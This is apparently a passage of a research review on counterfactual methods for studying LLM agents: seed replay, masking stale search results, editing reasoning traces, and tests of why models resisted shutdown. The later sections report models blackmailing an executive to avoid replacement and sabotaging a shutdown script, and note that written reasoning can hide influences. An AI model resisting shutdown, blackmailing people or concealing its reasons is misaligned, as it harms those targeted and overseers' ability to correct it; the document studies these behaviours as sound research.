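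Reusing the random seed gives the wrong draws when a rerun starts partway through a text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) therefore saves the state of the random number generator at every token. When the researchers changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve and continued the story with the same noise, it stayed the same for a while, then moved to a different ending. Even one extra word in the edited version shifts all the later noise to different places in the sentence, so shared noise is most useful for short outputs and early decisions.

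Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, applied the method to an agent that configures a mobile-phone network. An operator types a request, the agent chooses the settings, the network runs, and the agent reports on the results. To find out what a different request would have produced, the researchers:

1. save the noise behind the agent's settings and report
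2. estimate the network's random conditions from the recorded results
3. edit the request and generate new settings with the saved noise
4. run a simulator with those settings and the estimated conditions
5. generate the new report, again with the saved noise

They compared the results with a "true" alternative. To produce it, they reran a more detailed simulation, which stood in for the real network, with the edited request and the original seed. The average error in data speed was 0.15 with their method and 0.28 with a fresh run of the detailed simulation. A language model judged their method's report closest to the true one in 92 of 100 cases and the fresh run's report closest in the other eight. The test favours their method, because both the method and the true alternative keep the random conditions of the original run. An operator who wants to know how a new request usually turns out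 needs an average over many conditions.

Chatzi and colleagues also note that different sampling methods can produce the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened. What counts as "the same run with an edit" is therefore partly a matter of definition.

### When the noise is out of reach

Users of commercial models usually can't set the sampling noise, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even when set to always choose the most probable token, so researchers need fresh runs and a control that changes nothing. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test a correction to a failed run by replacing one action and letting the agent continue from there five times. They also rerun the original action five times from the same point and subtract its success rate from the correction's, which excludes recoveries that would have happened anyway.

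Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid the variation by keeping a finished response fixed. They feed it to the model under the original and the edited prompt and compare the next-token probabilities at each point in the response, which amounts to a series of one-step tests. Adding a suggestion to the prompt that the author of a story was in the wrong lowered one model's accuracy in judging such stories from 72.3% to 62.5%. They found an explicit mention of the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses, so an agent's written reasoning can't be trusted to list the inputs that influenced it.

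The tools' output can also vary between runs. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports replaying the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches came from text about when a login would expire, and nearly all of those replays still ended in the same database state as the original. But a live agent might react to the changed text, and a researcher could mistake that reaction for an effect of the edit.

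### Masking old search results

Developers often delete old tool outputs to save space, so testing whether an agent relies on them also has a practical use. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the five most recent tool outputs and replaced each older one with a placeholder naming the tool and its arguments. They left all the agent's reasoning and any error messages in place, and the agent could reopen a masked page.

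The tested models range from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent. All but the last row come from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents. BM25 is a simple keyword search, and AgentIR is a search model built for agents.

| Model | Search tool | Without masking | With masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BM25 | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 |
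| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | AgentIR | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AgentIR | 72.5 | 76.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AgentIR | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | AgentIR | 80.5 | 84.3 | +3.8 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | AgentIR | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Live web (GAIA) | 72.8 | 68.0 | −4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the search tool and the model work together. A weak search tool finds little useful evidence, so removing clutter helps only moderately. With a strong search tool, a mid-level model benefits most, because the evidence is there but the model can't ignore the clutter around it. The best models benefit less, because they can ignore the clutter and sometimes need an old page.

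The evidence that masking helps is stronger than the evidence that it harms. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the largest drop would be only five questions. Accuracy without masking is only a rough guide to the effect of masking. DeepSeek's model gained 3.8 points from a high starting level, and GPT-OSS-120B gained 8.0 points on another live-web test, where it started at 70.0%.

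Old outputs can affect individual answers even when masking them leaves the average unchanged. For GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, masking corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, while for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it corrected about three for every one it spoiled. Some answers would also have changed between two unmasked runs. With masking, GPT-OSS-120B made 69 more tool calls per question and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made 54 more, so part of the gain may come from extra searching rather than from removing the old outputs.

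To explain why masking often does little harm, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its text. Tool outputs made up more than 85% of the text but received 25.6% of the attention at the start of each new reasoning step, while the agent's earlier reasoning received 53.7%. The latest tool output got about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and each older one around 0.7%. This fits the idea that an agent reads a page once, writes down what it needs and works from its notes.

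Attention is only supporting evidence, since a robot policy described earlier attended heavily to a start marker that held no information about the task. An old page that receives little attention could also be decisive if it contains the answer. A more direct test would mask a page before or after the agent has written about it, in separate runs. If the notes replace the page, only the early masking should reduce performance much.

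### Contradicting the agent's reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaces the first step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory statement and reruns the agent from there. Another language model judges whether the new answer means the same as the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases.

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the written reasoning is theatre, and that the agent answers factual questions from what it learned in training. The difference between mathematics and the other subjects is plausible, because a model can recall a well-known fact but usually has to work out a sum. The numbers are doubtful, though, because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall figure of 77% on 30 reasoning traces, and the percentages for the three subjects can't all come from so few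 traces.

The edit also makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. In one example, the edited reasoning suddenly denied that humans cause global warming, which the agent was very unlikely to write itself. Khanzadeh reports that agents often noticed such contradictions and corrected them. If the later reasoning then produced the answer, the unchanged answer shows only that the agent could recover from one bad step.

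Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this objection in a scenario where a model threatened with replacement can blackmail an executive over an affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs barely changed how often it chose blackmail. The researchers also had the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An inserted sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is.

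Deleting a sentence has the opposite problem, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then used KL divergence to measure how much the outcomes changed. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and their complete absence produced a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. This is evidence that the stated wish to survive did not cause the blackmail, but the model could still read about its replacement in the prompt, and that could have influenced it without appearing in the reasoning.

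### Why did models resist shutdown?

Editing the prompt can test such a motive more directly. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script while working through a series of maths problems. The models might have been protecting themselves, or they might have thought finishing the problems took priority. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) edited the prompt in ways for which these two explanations predict different behaviour.

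In their version, the model runs a command to request each problem. On the third request, it receives a notice that the next request will shut it down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it immediately made another request, so trying to submit answers early counted as a failure. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7 |
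| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84 |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over every other instruction | 100 |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100 |

A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance in the last two conditions. The final condition is especially informative because the model still faces shutdown but no longer has to abandon its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. However, besides changing the priorities, the clearer instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, the model had raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

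Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. They conclude that this setting is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

Palisade replied that it had never blamed a general survival drive and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their task. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* likewise describes models resisting shutdown to keep pursuing their goals. The two groups disagree more about how well clearer instructions prevent resistance. Palisade found that some models still resisted when given clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own.

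Some readers objected that resisting shutdown to complete a task is worrying enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the model keeps running. The researchers answered that a goal set by the prompt is less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, since the prompt can also limit it. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's tests of the blackmail scenario, where most models still chose blackmail when the prompt gave them no goal and said that their replacement had the same priorities. The explanation for the maths problems may therefore not apply in other settings.
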